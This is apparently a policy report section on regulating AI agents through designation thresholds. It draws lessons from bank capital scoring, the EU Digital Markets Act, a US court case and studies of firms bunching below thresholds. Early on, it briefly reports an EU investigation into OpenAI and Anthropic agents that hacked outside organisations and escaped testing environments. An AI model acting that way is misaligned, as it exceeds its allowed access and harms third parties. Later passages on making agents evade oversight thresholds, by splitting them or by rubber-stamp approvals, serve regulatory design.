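By early December 2026, there was no public sign that the European Commission had designated a model under Annex XIII or accepted a provider's rebuttal. A rebuttal might not have become public, because *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* directs companies to file notifications and requests for reassessment through a confidential platform. However, Article 52 requires the Commission to publish and update a list of models with systemic risk, while protecting trade secrets.

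The Commission gained its enforcement powers over these models on August 2, 2026, and has used them in other ways. It sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, with extra questions for providers of models with systemic risk, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler). *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the requests went to more than 30 companies. A Commission spokesman said in September that it could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases. The experts who can issue alerts held their second regular meeting on November 23, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*.

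Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports that the first test of these powers is an EU investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that hacked outside organisations. It is uncertain whether the Act covers models that escape a testing environment, because its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research and development before they reach the market. An agent can do damage before anyone sells it, so a duty based on agency should begin when the agent gets access to real systems.

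### How the Basel Committee scores banks

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for bank regulators, published a method in 2011 for identifying banks whose failure could damage the global financial system. The method scores each bank by how much damage its failure would do, not by how likely it is to fail. Banks identified this way must hold extra capital, which absorbs losses and makes failure less likely.

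The method has five equally weighted categories. Each has one to four indicators, such as a bank's payments or its holdings of complex derivatives. Supervisors divide the bank's figure for each indicator by the total for a sample of roughly the world's 75 largest banks, then express the share in basis points, or hundredths of a percent. Suppose a bank has €300 billion of the sample's €10 trillion in claims on other financial institutions. Its share is 3%, or 300 basis points. If its shares for the other two indicators of interconnectedness are 200 and 160 basis points, its score for that category is the average, 220.

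The table gives the invented bank's other categories too.

| Category | What it measures | Score | Score after the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | Total exposures | 240 | 240 |
| Cross-border activity | Claims and liabilities in other countries | 110 | 110 |
| Interconnectedness | Claims on and debts to other financial institutions; securities issued | 220 | 220 |
| Substitutability | Payments, custody of clients' assets, underwriting, trading volume | 950 | 500 |
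| Complexity | Derivatives, assets that are hard to value, securities held for trading or sale | 180 | 180 |
| Average | | 340 | 250 |

A bank qualifies as systemically important if it scores 130 points or more. Its score determines its bucket, which sets its surcharge as a percentage of its risk-weighted assets.

| Score | Extra capital |
|---|---|
| 130–229 | 1.0% |
| 230–329 | 1.5% |
| 330–429 | 2.0% |
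| 430–529 | 2.5% |
| 530–629 | 3.5% |

The example bank scores 250, so its surcharge is 1.5%. With €1 trillion in risk-weighted assets, it needs €15 billion of extra capital. The Committee intends the top bucket to stay empty. If a bank enters it, the Committee will add a higher one, so that a bank always faces a higher surcharge if it keeps growing.

The cap on substitutability lowers the example bank's score by 90 points and its surcharge by half a percentage point. The Committee added the cap in 2013 after finding that this category affected some banks' scores more than it had intended. A few banks can have very large shares of services such as holding investors' securities. Paruolo and colleagues found the same gap between stated weight and actual influence in national indices. The Committee proposed removing the cap in 2017 but kept it after consultation.

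The cap works in the opposite way to a gate. It limits the category score to 500, which at a weight of 20% adds at most 100 points, and a bank needs 130 to qualify. A bank could handle most of the world's securities custody and still not qualify on that basis alone. That would be a serious omission if nobody could replace the bank after a failure. The Committee relies on supervisors to correct such cases by adding a bank or moving it to another bucket, but it expects this to be rare, and other countries' supervisors review the reasons. Two of the first 29 banks on the list were added on their home supervisors' judgement.

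A bank's score also depends on its competitors. Suppose the sample's totals grow by 25% while the example bank stays the same. Its four uncapped scores fall by a fifth and substitutability remains at the cap, so its average falls from 250 to 220. Its surcharge drops to 1.0%, which releases €5 billion of capital, even though its failure would do as much damage as before. If every bank doubled in size, no score would change. Before the cap, the scores of 75 banks always average about 133.

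This relative scoring keeps the list from growing just because of inflation and lets regulators concentrate on the banks that matter most at any time. It would be a poor choice for agents, because if every company gave its agents control of physical equipment, a relative score could stay flat while the danger increased. Autonomy levels also can't be converted into shares, because they don't add up to a total. A regulator could instead calculate shares of something countable, such as the value of payments that agents make without approval.

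Buckets are more useful than a single heavy duty because a firm slightly above the cut-off gets only a small surcharge, so a small error in its score does less harm. The surcharge still jumps at each boundary, and some banks shrink their reported figures at the end of the year to stay in a lower bucket.

### The gatekeeper test for online platforms

The EU's Digital Markets Act of 2022 imposes duties on "gatekeepers", companies that have a significant impact on the EU market, run a service that is an important gateway between businesses and their customers, and have a lasting position. Because officials could disagree about whether a company meets each criterion, the law sets a numerical threshold for all three.

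| Requirement | The law presumes it if |
|---|---|
| Significant impact | EU turnover was at least €7.5 billion in each of the last three years, or market value averaged at least €75 billion in the last year; and the company offers the same service in at least three EU countries |
| Important gateway | The service has at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU |
| Lasting position | The service had that many users in each of the last three years |

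The presumption applies only if a company meets every numerical threshold. The Commission can still designate a company that falls below a threshold after investigating qualitative factors, such as how hard it is for users to leave. A company that meets all the thresholds can try to rebut the presumption, under a provision worded almost the same as the one later used in the AI Act. It can't do so by arguing that its size makes it efficient.

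Unlike the AI Act's procedure, this one has a public record.

| Service | Met the numbers | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| TikTok | Yes | Designated in September 2023; the EU's General Court upheld the decision in 2024 |
| Gmail, Outlook.com, Samsung's web browser | Yes | Not designated, because the companies' arguments succeeded |
| Apple's iMessage, Microsoft's Bing | Yes | Not designated, after investigations that ended in February 2024 |
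| Apple's iPadOS | No | Designated in April 2024, after an investigation |

The qualitative route allowed the Commission to designate iPadOS, Apple's tablet software, even though it had slightly too few ordinary users to meet the numerical thresholds. The Commission let the number of business users, eleven times the requirement, offset that shortfall. It also considered that iPadOS's user numbers were rising and that users and businesses were locked in. It had to explain its reasoning in a decision that Apple could challenge.

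The presumption saved the Commission work without making its decisions automatic. Companies rebutted it for several services, which suggests that the numerical thresholds alone would have covered too many services. The Commission must review each gatekeeper's status at least every three years.

### Why a court annulled MetLife's designation

The US Congress created the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a group of financial regulators, after the 2008 crisis. The council can place a financial company that isn't a bank under Federal Reserve supervision if its distress or activities could threaten the country's financial stability. The law lists ten considerations, including debt, links to other firms, importance as a lender and existing regulation, and allows any other risk-related factor the council considers appropriate. It sets no weights or thresholds. A designation needs the votes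 of two-thirds of the members, including the Treasury Secretary.

In 2012, the council published guidance that organised these factors into six groups. It used three of them (size, interconnectedness and lack of substitutes) to assess how much damage a company's distress would do, and the other three (debt, the risk of running short of cash, and existing oversight) to assess how vulnerable the company was to distress. The guidance also included a screening rule for deciding which companies to examine. A company had to have at least $50 billion in assets and exceed one of five other thresholds, such as $20 billion in debt.

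The council designated the insurer MetLife in December 2014, and MetLife sued. In March 2016, Judge Rosemary Collyer of the federal district court in Washington annulled the designation. She rejected MetLife's argument that it was not the kind of company the law covered, but found fundamental faults in how the council had reached its decision.

The council had departed from its own guidance without admitting it. The guidance led companies to expect an assessment of their vulnerability, but the council assumed that MetLife was already in distress and considered only the consequences. It had also promised to ask whether the damage would be severe enough to harm the wider economy, but it described how losses could spread to other firms without properly estimating them or showing that they would do such harm. The council had also refused to consider what the designation would cost MetLife. The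 judge relied on a 2015 Supreme Court decision that an environmental regulator had to consider costs before deciding whether regulation was appropriate. She reasoned that a costly designation could make the company more vulnerable.

The council appealed, then dropped the case in 2018 under a new administration, so no higher court decided the question. The council's defenders reasonably point out that the law refers to what could happen if a company were in distress, that the Basel method also ignores the likelihood of failure, and that regulators were badly wrong in 2008 about which companies were likely to fail. The council's 2019 guidance required it to assess both likelihood and costs, but its 2023 guidance dropped these requirements.

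The judgment did not prohibit unweighted factors. The council lost largely because it had published a method and then used a different one. An authority that promises to assess an agent's autonomy and efficacy, and then designates it on efficacy alone, could lose for the same reason.

### A designation for agents

These regimes contain the elements needed for a designation based on agency. The illustrative version below takes its levels from the gate used earlier for the example agents.

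The law would begin with a gate that automatically gives the status to any agent with efficacy of at least 4 over a listed critical service, such as electricity, water or hospital care. Unlike the earlier gate, this one would exclude an agent that runs a home aquarium. The operator could challenge the assessor's efficacy level but couldn't argue that close supervision made the agent safe, because the duties would exist partly to maintain that supervision.

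A rebuttable presumption would cover agents with autonomy of at least 4 and efficacy of at least 3. How dangerous these agents are depends more on the details of the deployment, so the firm would get a chance to explain those details.

The authority would also have a reserve power to designate other agents based on four criteria: how many people an agent affects, whether its mistakes are reversible, what data it can access, and how many deployments share the same model.

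| Agent | Gate | Presumption | Reserve power | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid controller | Met | Not needed | Not needed | Designated |
| Coding agent | Not met | Met | Not needed | Designated unless the firm rebuts |
| Research assistant | Not met | Not met | Possible if many courts or clinics rely on it | Not designated at present |
| Game player | Not met | Not met | No grounds while it stays in a simulation | Not designated |

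The grounds for rebuttal would be the hardest part to write. The AI Act doesn't count safeguards, which makes sense for a model, but permissions are part of an agent's profile. One workable test is whether a limit would hold if the agent tried to break it. Suppose one company's coding agent works only on a test server, with no customer data and no passwords for live systems. That company should be able to rebut the presumption, because the agent can't do serious damage however it behaves. A second company's agent can change the live billing system, but the company argues that the agent has always asked for help when its instructions required it. This argument should fail because it depends on the agent continuing to behave well.

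The authority would have to give reasons for each decision. For the coding agent, it would have to name the harm, explain how the agent could cause it, and estimate its size. It is less clear whether the authority should also compare costs and benefits for each agent. Suppose the second company's agent has a 2% chance each year of causing a €5 million loss, and the duties would prevent half of such losses. The expected benefit is €50,000 a year, more than a compliance cost of €30,000. If the chance is 1%, the expected benefit is €25,000, less than the compliance cost. Nobody has measured these probabilities well enough to distinguish 1% from 2%. Lawmakers could instead compare costs and benefits once, when they choose the levels, and leave the authority to decide whether an agent meets them.

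The firm that deploys an agent would have two weeks to notify the authority after a new tool, permission or model pushed the agent past a threshold. The firm's duties would begin as soon as the agent crossed the threshold, as they do under the AI Act. The authority would review each designation every year, and sooner if the firm permanently removed the permission that had led to the designation. A fixed wait of six months would be too long, since a firm can change an agent's access in an afternoon. The authority would need evidence that the removal was permanent, so that a firm couldn't avoid its duties by removing the permission for a week.

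### What does not carry over from banks

The Basel method uses indicators measured in money. Banks take most of them from audited accounts or from reports that supervisors inspect, and a euro of derivatives means roughly the same thing at every bank. An agency level, by contrast, is an assessor's judgement, and assessors can disagree. A firm could reasonably contest whether its coding agent has an efficacy of 2 or 3, and the answer would decide whether the presumption covered that agent.

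The law could reduce these disputes by defining its conditions with facts an inspector can check. "Can change a live system without a person's approval" is easier to prove than "autonomy 4 with efficacy 3". This would lose some of the profile's detail, and lawmakers would have to update the descriptions as agents changed. It would also, perhaps for the better, make the law more like a list of dangerous permissions than a measure of agency.

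Banks also change slowly enough for an annual score. Supervisors use year-end figures and publish the list the following November. A bank that moves up then has more than a year to raise the capital. An agent's profile might change several times in that period. Basing the designation on the highest level that users can turn on would make it stable enough to regulate, but would overstate the risk of agents that nobody uses at that level.

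Deciding case by case is practical only when there are few cases. The Basel method covers about 30 banks, the Commission had designated seven gatekeepers by mid-2024, and the US council has designated only four companies that weren't banks. Agents could number in the hundreds of thousands. If 100,000 deployments met the presumption, firms contested 1% of them and each case took 200 hours, the authority would need 200,000 hours, or about 125 people for a year. It could avoid much of this work by deciding for whole classes of deployment, such as all coding agents confined to a test server, and letting firms check for themselves whether their deployments belong to one.

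A bank knows its own balance sheet, but there may be no single company that knows an agent's full profile. The developer knows how the model performs in tests, while the customer knows which systems the agent can reach and whether anyone reads its requests for approval. The customer therefore has to have the duty to notify the authority, and the developer a duty to supply test results. Even then, nobody would see the total effect of thousands of deployments of one model that are each too limited to qualify for designation. Before the authority could use its reserve power against that risk, it would need developers to report how many deployments there are, and they don't always know.

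## How firms respond to thresholds

A firm that knows where a threshold lies can change its agent, or its description of the agent, to land on the side it prefers. If all the duties begin at the threshold, a small change can save the firm a lot of money. This usually leads to bunching, where more firms or products than expected fall just on the favourable side of the threshold.

### Why a jump in cost empties the range above it

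Suppose a law imposes duties costing €30,000 a year on any firm whose agents make more than 1,000 payments a month without a person's approval. A firm saves €50 a year in staff time for each monthly payment it hands over to its agents.

| Monthly payments the firm could hand over | Extra saving from going past 1,000 | Cost of duties | Cheapest choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,200 | €10,000 | €30,000 | Stop at 1,000 |
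| 1,500 | €25,000 | €30,000 | Stop at 1,000 |
| 1,600 | €30,000 | €30,000 | Either |
| 2,000 | €50,000 | €30,000 | Hand over all 2,000 |

Suppose there are 10 firms in each 100-payment interval, so that 60 firms could hand over between 1,000 and 1,600 payments. All 60 stop at 1,000, leaving no firms between 1,001 and 1,600.

Economists call a jump like this a notch. *Behavioral Responses to Notches* (Kleven and Waseem, 2012) developed a way to measure its effects, using records of all personal income tax filers in Pakistan from 2006 to 2008. Pakistan taxed a person's whole income at one rate, which rose at each bracket boundary, so earning slightly more could reduce take-home pay. For example, if the rate rises from 10% to 12% above 100,000 rupees, someone who earns 100,000 keeps 90,000, but someone who earns 102,000 keeps 89,760.

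Kleven and Waseem counted taxpayers in income bands 100 rupees wide. They fitted a smooth curve to the counts, leaving out the bands near each boundary. They then used the curve to estimate how many people would have been in those bands without the jump. The surplus just below the boundary measures bunching, and the shortfall just above it shows where those people would otherwise have been.

Suppose the same method finds 36 more firms than expected at 1,000 payments, and 24 firms between 1,000 and 1,600, where the curve predicts 60. Those 24 firms would save money by stopping at 1,000, so 40% of the affected firms (24 of the 60) haven't responded. If they all eventually did, bunching would rise from 36 to 36 ÷ 0.6 = 60.

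In Pakistan, about 90% of wage earners and 50% to 80% of self-employed people failed to respond to income tax thresholds even where earning less would have left them with more money. If nothing had held them back, bunching below the thresholds would have been about ten times as large among wage earners and two to five times as large among the self-employed. People with experience of filing tax returns made this mistake less often. Firms may similarly respond weakly to a new AI law at first and more strongly once they have advisers who know it.

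Detecting bunching depends on judgement about where to draw the curve and which bands to leave out. It also needs a scale with many small steps. Agency levels that run from 0 to 5 are too coarse for a useful curve, so a regulator would have to use something countable, such as payments or the share of actions that a person approves.

### French firms at 50 employees

The best-known example of bunching by firms comes from France, where an employer with 50 or more workers has to set up a works council and a health and safety committee, among other duties. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) uses tax records from 1995 to 2007, mainly for about 200,000 manufacturing firms. Many more firms had 49 employees than 50. The researchers compared the observed sizes with the pattern that firm sizes usually follow, and estimated that the duties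 cost firms the equivalent of a 2.3% tax on labour. In their model, a firm crosses the threshold only if it can grow to about 59 workers. The researchers estimated the cost to the economy at 3.4% of GDP, or 1.3% if wages could fall freely.

French tax returns show a spike in the number of firms with 49 employees, but employers report their own headcount and officials don't check it. In *Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees*, Askenazy, Breda and colleagues (2022) recalculated headcount from payroll records, using the tax form's definition, and the spike disappeared. The share of firms that under-reported their size rose from about 50% to 70% at the threshold. Under-reporting also seems to have let firms escape their duties. The share with a works council the following year jumped from about 25% to 60% when declared size passed 49, but hardly changed when actual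 size passed 49.

This undermines the spike as evidence that firms stop hiring, but it doesn't fully refute the cost estimate. Garicano and colleagues got similar results when they also used payroll data, because their estimate depends mainly on a shortage of firms at all sizes above the threshold.

A later study for the French government, *Comment se comportent les entreprises à l'approche des seuils d'effectif* (Mikayelyan, Moura and Zbalah, 2025), suggests a smaller effect. In 2018 tax returns, 1,213 firms declared 49 employees and only 537 declared 50. Payroll records again showed no spike, but they did show about 4,400 more firms than expected with 30 to 49 employees, so the threshold may discourage growth well before a firm reaches it. The researchers consider this effect modest, and their estimate assumes that firm sizes would otherwise follow a straight line on a logarithmic chart.

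### Year-end banking and heavier cars

Large banks make real changes to lower their scores, but many of these changes don't last. The scores that set their capital surcharges depend mostly on year-end balance sheets. Behn, Mangiante and colleagues (2022) found that systemically important banks cut back a range of activities at year-end, which lowers their capital requirements. The effect was stronger in banks that had more to gain or could adjust their balance sheets more easily, as one would expect if the cuts were deliberate.

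Another study of European Union banks, reported by Investment Executive, found that a few had avoided designation altogether in some years. According to FX Markets' *Basel Committee prepares crackdown on bank ‘window dressing’*, the committee's research attributed about half of the contraction it observed to window dressing, so the rule does not explain all of the year-end fall. A bank that shrinks for a few days is no safer for the rest of the year, and Behn and colleagues warn that the cuts may also disrupt markets that rely on its services.

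Car makers responded to Japan's fuel-economy rules by changing their cars. The rules set targets that became easier in steps as cars got heavier. Suppose cars under 1,500 kilograms must travel 15 kilometres on a litre of fuel and all others only 13. The maker of a 1,490-kilogram car that travels 14 could comply by improving the engine or by adding 10 kilograms.

Ito and Sallee (2018), in *The Economics of Attribute-Based Regulation*, found that carmakers did add weight. In an earlier draft, they reported that 10% of Japanese vehicles bunched at the weight steps. They estimated the harm from the extra weight at $1,500 per affected car sold, or about $700 million a year. The regulation was meant to save fuel, but it gave carmakers a reason to build heavier cars, which used more fuel and were more dangerous to other people in a crash.

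### Telling avoidance from compliance

Bunching below an AI threshold could mean that the law is working. Suppose duties apply to agents with autonomy of at least 4 and efficacy of at least 3, and a company wants its coding agent to fall below this threshold. It could falsely state that a person approves every change, as French firms misstated their headcounts. It could remove the agent's access to live systems on the day of the assessment and restore it a week later, as banks temporarily shrink their balance sheets. Or it could permanently confine the agent to a test server, which lowers the risk as the law intended.

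A public register would show the same levels for the company's agent in all three cases. To tell the cases apart, a regulator needs evidence from outside the assessment, such as logs from an ordinary week or a count of harmful actions before and after the change. If many agents move below the threshold but the harm they do stays the same, the firms have probably changed their paperwork or something that doesn't affect how dangerous the agents are.

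### Responses to compute thresholds

The European Union presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk, so a developer could gain by stopping just short of that threshold. No public evidence clearly shows a developer doing this. Such evidence would be hard to find because developers estimate their own totals, too few models are near the threshold to test whether they cluster just below it, and a developer may also choose a smaller model because it is cheaper to train and run.

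A more predictable problem is that a fixed threshold will cover more and more models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives median projections of 165 models above 10²⁵ operations and 81 above 10²⁶ by the end of 2028. These projections suggest that a threshold meant for a few leading models could soon cover many ordinary ones.

The computer scientist Sara Hooker objects that compute is a poor proxy for risk. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes her view that fixed thresholds are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk", and describes several ways to get a more capable model without much more training compute. A developer can train a small model on the outputs of a large one, or give a model additional training for a particular purpose, which typically uses less than 1% of the original compute. A model can also do more computation when it answers a question.

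Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies AI governance, examines that last possibility in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025). If a company uses enough compute to run a model below the threshold, it might perform as well as one above it. Ord notes that these gains can level off, so adding compute can't improve an old model indefinitely. A threshold that included this compute would depend on how each customer uses the model, which is much harder for a regulator to monitor than a single training run.

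Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defend compute thresholds in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) as one tool among many. Because training compute is related to capability and easier to measure than most alternatives, regulators can use it to decide which models to examine more closely, then supplement it with capability tests. This is a good response to the claim that compute thresholds are useless, but it doesn't justify exempting every model below a threshold. The EU's rules partly reflect this limitation, because the European Commission can designate models below the threshold, and a recital of the AI Act counts compute used for fine-tuning and for generating synthetic training data.

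Most of the methods Hooker and Ord describe have ordinary commercial uses. A developer who trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one may only want a product that runs cheaply, even if the result falls below a legal threshold. A rule against deliberate avoidance wouldn't apply to that developer, so the threshold itself has to be updated as the technology changes.

### Level 2 driving systems

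Driver assistance is the closest existing case in which a grade of autonomy may have shaped how companies design and label products. On the Society of Automotive Engineers' scale, a Level 2 system steers and controls the car's speed while the driver watches the road. At Level 3, the car must watch the road and the driver may look away. Moving from Level 2 to Level 3 can also shift much of the legal responsibility to the manufacturer.

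California requires companies that test cars at Level 3 or above to get a permit and report how often a person has to take over. In 2020, Tesla told the state's Department of Motor Vehicles that its city-driving software was Level 2 and that it expected the finished version to stay at that level. The company nevertheless sold the software in a package called "Full Self-Driving Capability", and didn't add "Supervised" to the software's name until 2024. Other companies advertise "Level 2+" systems, a grade that doesn't exist in the engineers' standard and that suggests more automation, even though the driver is still responsible for watching the road.

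A Level 2 system is safe only if the driver supervises it. In 2024, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research group funded by insurers, rated 14 partial-automation systems on their safeguards for keeping drivers attentive, and gave 11 of the systems a poor rating. The same year, the US road-safety regulator finished an investigation of Tesla's Autopilot, in which it identified at least 13 fatal crashes where foreseeable misuse by drivers had apparently played a role.

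This doesn't prove that companies chose Level 2 to avoid responsibility. A company that isn't sure its software can drive safely without supervision ought to choose Level 2, as the law intends. But the level depends partly on what the company tells the driver to do, so a company can have its software do more of the driving without moving to a higher level.

Courts and officials can still consider more than the grade a company chooses for its system. In August 2025, a Florida jury found Tesla one-third responsible for a fatal 2019 crash involving Autopilot, even though the driver was supposed to be supervising. In December 2025, California's Department of Motor Vehicles found that Tesla's marketing of its driving features was misleading. Both decisions came years after Tesla chose its labels, so such rulings are a slow way to correct a misleading grade.

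### What agent developers might do

There is little direct evidence about AI agents because few legal duties depend on their autonomy yet. Two responses seem likely if that changes.

First, a firm can lower an agent's autonomy level by having a person approve its actions, even if that person approves everything. A reviewer who gets 1,000 requests in an eight-hour day has about 29 seconds for each, with no breaks. Anthropic found that experienced users of Claude Code often let it work without manual approval. They weren't avoiding a law, but their behaviour suggests that people would find compulsory approvals tedious and might soon stop reading the requests.

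A developer could also split one agent into several. For example, the coding agent's developer could replace it with two agents. One writes changes without supervision but can't install them (autonomy 4, efficacy 2), and the other automatically installs any change that passes a test (autonomy 1, efficacy 3). Neither agent meets the condition by itself, but together they can do everything the original did. Developers could also lower a score that counts tools by combining several tools into one.

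Mikayelyan and colleagues found no sign that French firms near 50 employees were creating subsidiaries to stay below the threshold. This is only weak evidence that developers won't split AI agents to avoid a threshold, because French law can pool the workers of linked companies, which makes splitting less useful, and dividing a company is much harder than dividing software. Developers also have good reasons to split systems, since an agent with fewer permissions can do less damage if an attacker takes it over.

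### Remedies and what they cost

The most direct remedy is to make duties increase gradually. In the payments example, the law could charge firms €20 a year for each monthly payment above 1,000 instead of imposing €30,000 of duties at once. A firm with 2,500 payments would still pay €30,000, but each payment above 1,000 would save €50 and cost €20, so no firm would have a reason to stop there. In 2008, Pakistan let wage earners choose a tax schedule without jumps, and Kleven and Waseem found that the bunching disappeared.

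US bank regulators are moving in this direction. The Federal Reserve's *Regulatory Capital Rule (Regulation Q)* (2026), proposed in March, would reduce the jumps in large banks' capital surcharges. According to Jones Day's *US Banking Agencies Propose Sweeping Overhaul of Capital Framework* (2026), the surcharge would rise in steps of 0.1 percentage points instead of the present 0.5. For a bank with $1 trillion in risk-weighted assets, each step would then require $1 billion in extra capital instead of $5 billion.

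However, more steps mean more boundaries to calculate and dispute. Many duties also can't increase gradually. For example, a firm either has to report an incident or doesn't. Agency levels are a poor basis for a gradual charge because they are only ordinal. A regulator could instead charge by the number or value of unapproved payments, but these measure only part of an agent's power.

Averaging measurements over time makes brief changes less useful to firms. Suppose a bank has a score of 240 for eleven months and cuts it to 220 in December. Under the Basel rules, its year-end score puts it in the 1.0% bucket, but its average of 238 would put it in the 1.5% bucket. The ECB (2023) suggested averaging, and the Federal Reserve's proposal would apply it to several measurements that banks now take on a single date. The Basel Committee still used year-end figures for its 2025 assessment.

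Averaging requires more data, and three industry associations (GFMA, IIF and ISDA) argue that frequent measurement isn't worthwhile for some indicators, such as holdings of assets that are hard to value and hard to trade quickly. For agents, averages could also hide danger. An agent with an efficacy of 5 for one week and 1 for the rest of the year has an average of 1.08, but it could have caused a blackout during the week at 5. A regulator should therefore average volumes, such as payments, but for permissions use the highest level reached.

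Since 2020, a firm in France has had to stay above a headcount threshold for five years in a row before the duties apply. This gives growing firms time to prepare. In tax returns, the ratio of firms with 50 or 51 employees to firms with 48 or 49 rose from 0.39 in 2016 to 0.52 in 2022. But the rise began before the rule took effect, and Mikayelyan and colleagues found no change in the payroll data. A five-year wait would also be far too long for AI agents, which could do a lot of damage before any duties applied.

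To deal with splitting, a law could treat agents as one system when one agent's output can trigger another's action without an independent check. Sharing a model shouldn't be enough to link them, because that would combine thousands of unrelated deployments. The two coding agents would count as one system under this test, unless a person or a reliable separate system could stop a harmful change before it was installed. Companies would have to keep a map of how their agents connect, which would be expensive when the agents belong to different firms, and a regulator would have to decide which checks are independent.

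A general ban on avoidance can cover methods that lawmakers didn't foresee. Article 13 of the EU's Digital Markets Act prohibits companies from dividing up their services, by contract or through technical design, to get around its numerical thresholds. The Commission can still designate a company that tries this as a gatekeeper. The Act also prohibits gatekeepers from undermining their duties by other means, such as interface design.

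It is hard to prove why a company divided its system. A developer may have separated two agents to improve security, to reduce its legal duties, or both. If a ban on dividing systems to avoid these duties is too broad, developers may keep everything in one powerful agent because they fear that a safer design will look like avoidance. Lawmakers could reduce this risk by publishing examples of acceptable designs, but they would need to update the examples often.

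To catch false reporting, auditors need to check what agents and their supervisors actually do. French officials could have compared declared headcounts with payroll records, which employers had stronger reasons to keep accurate. For agents, auditors could examine logs of permissions, actions and approval times. They could also test reviewers by secretly inserting requests that look harmful but can't cause damage. If a reviewer caught 60 out of 60 such requests, auditors could be about 95% confident that the reviewer misses fewer than 5% of similar ones.

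Audits deter false reports only if the expected penalty is larger than the saving from false reporting. A firm that saves €30,000 a year this way and has a 5% chance of an audit gains on average if the penalty is below €600,000, assuming an audit would always find the false report. More frequent audits would allow smaller penalties but require more inspectors. Logs contain customers' data and detailed records of employees' work, so rules would need to limit what auditors could collect and how long they could keep it.

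Finally, lawmakers can let officials update a threshold without passing a new law. Officials could then raise a compute threshold to keep it from covering too many models, or lower an autonomy or efficacy threshold if agents below it turned out to be dangerous. But they may be slow to use this power. Financial Services Forum's *The 2026 GSIB Surcharge Proposal* (2026), a bank industry publication, complains that the Federal Reserve promised in 2015 to re-evaluate its surcharge formula periodically and didn't do so until 2026.

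Every update also gives companies a chance to lobby for weaker rules. Jones Day reports that the Federal Reserve's proposal would lower the average surcharge from 2.7% to 2.3%. Better Markets (2026), an advocacy group, opposes the one-time reduction in the formula and wants capital requirements to rise instead. The proposal would also adjust the formula automatically each year for economic growth and inflation, which leaves less room for lobbying. Officials have no comparable statistic for adjusting an agency threshold, so they would have to justify each change with evidence about the harm that agents above and below it had caused.
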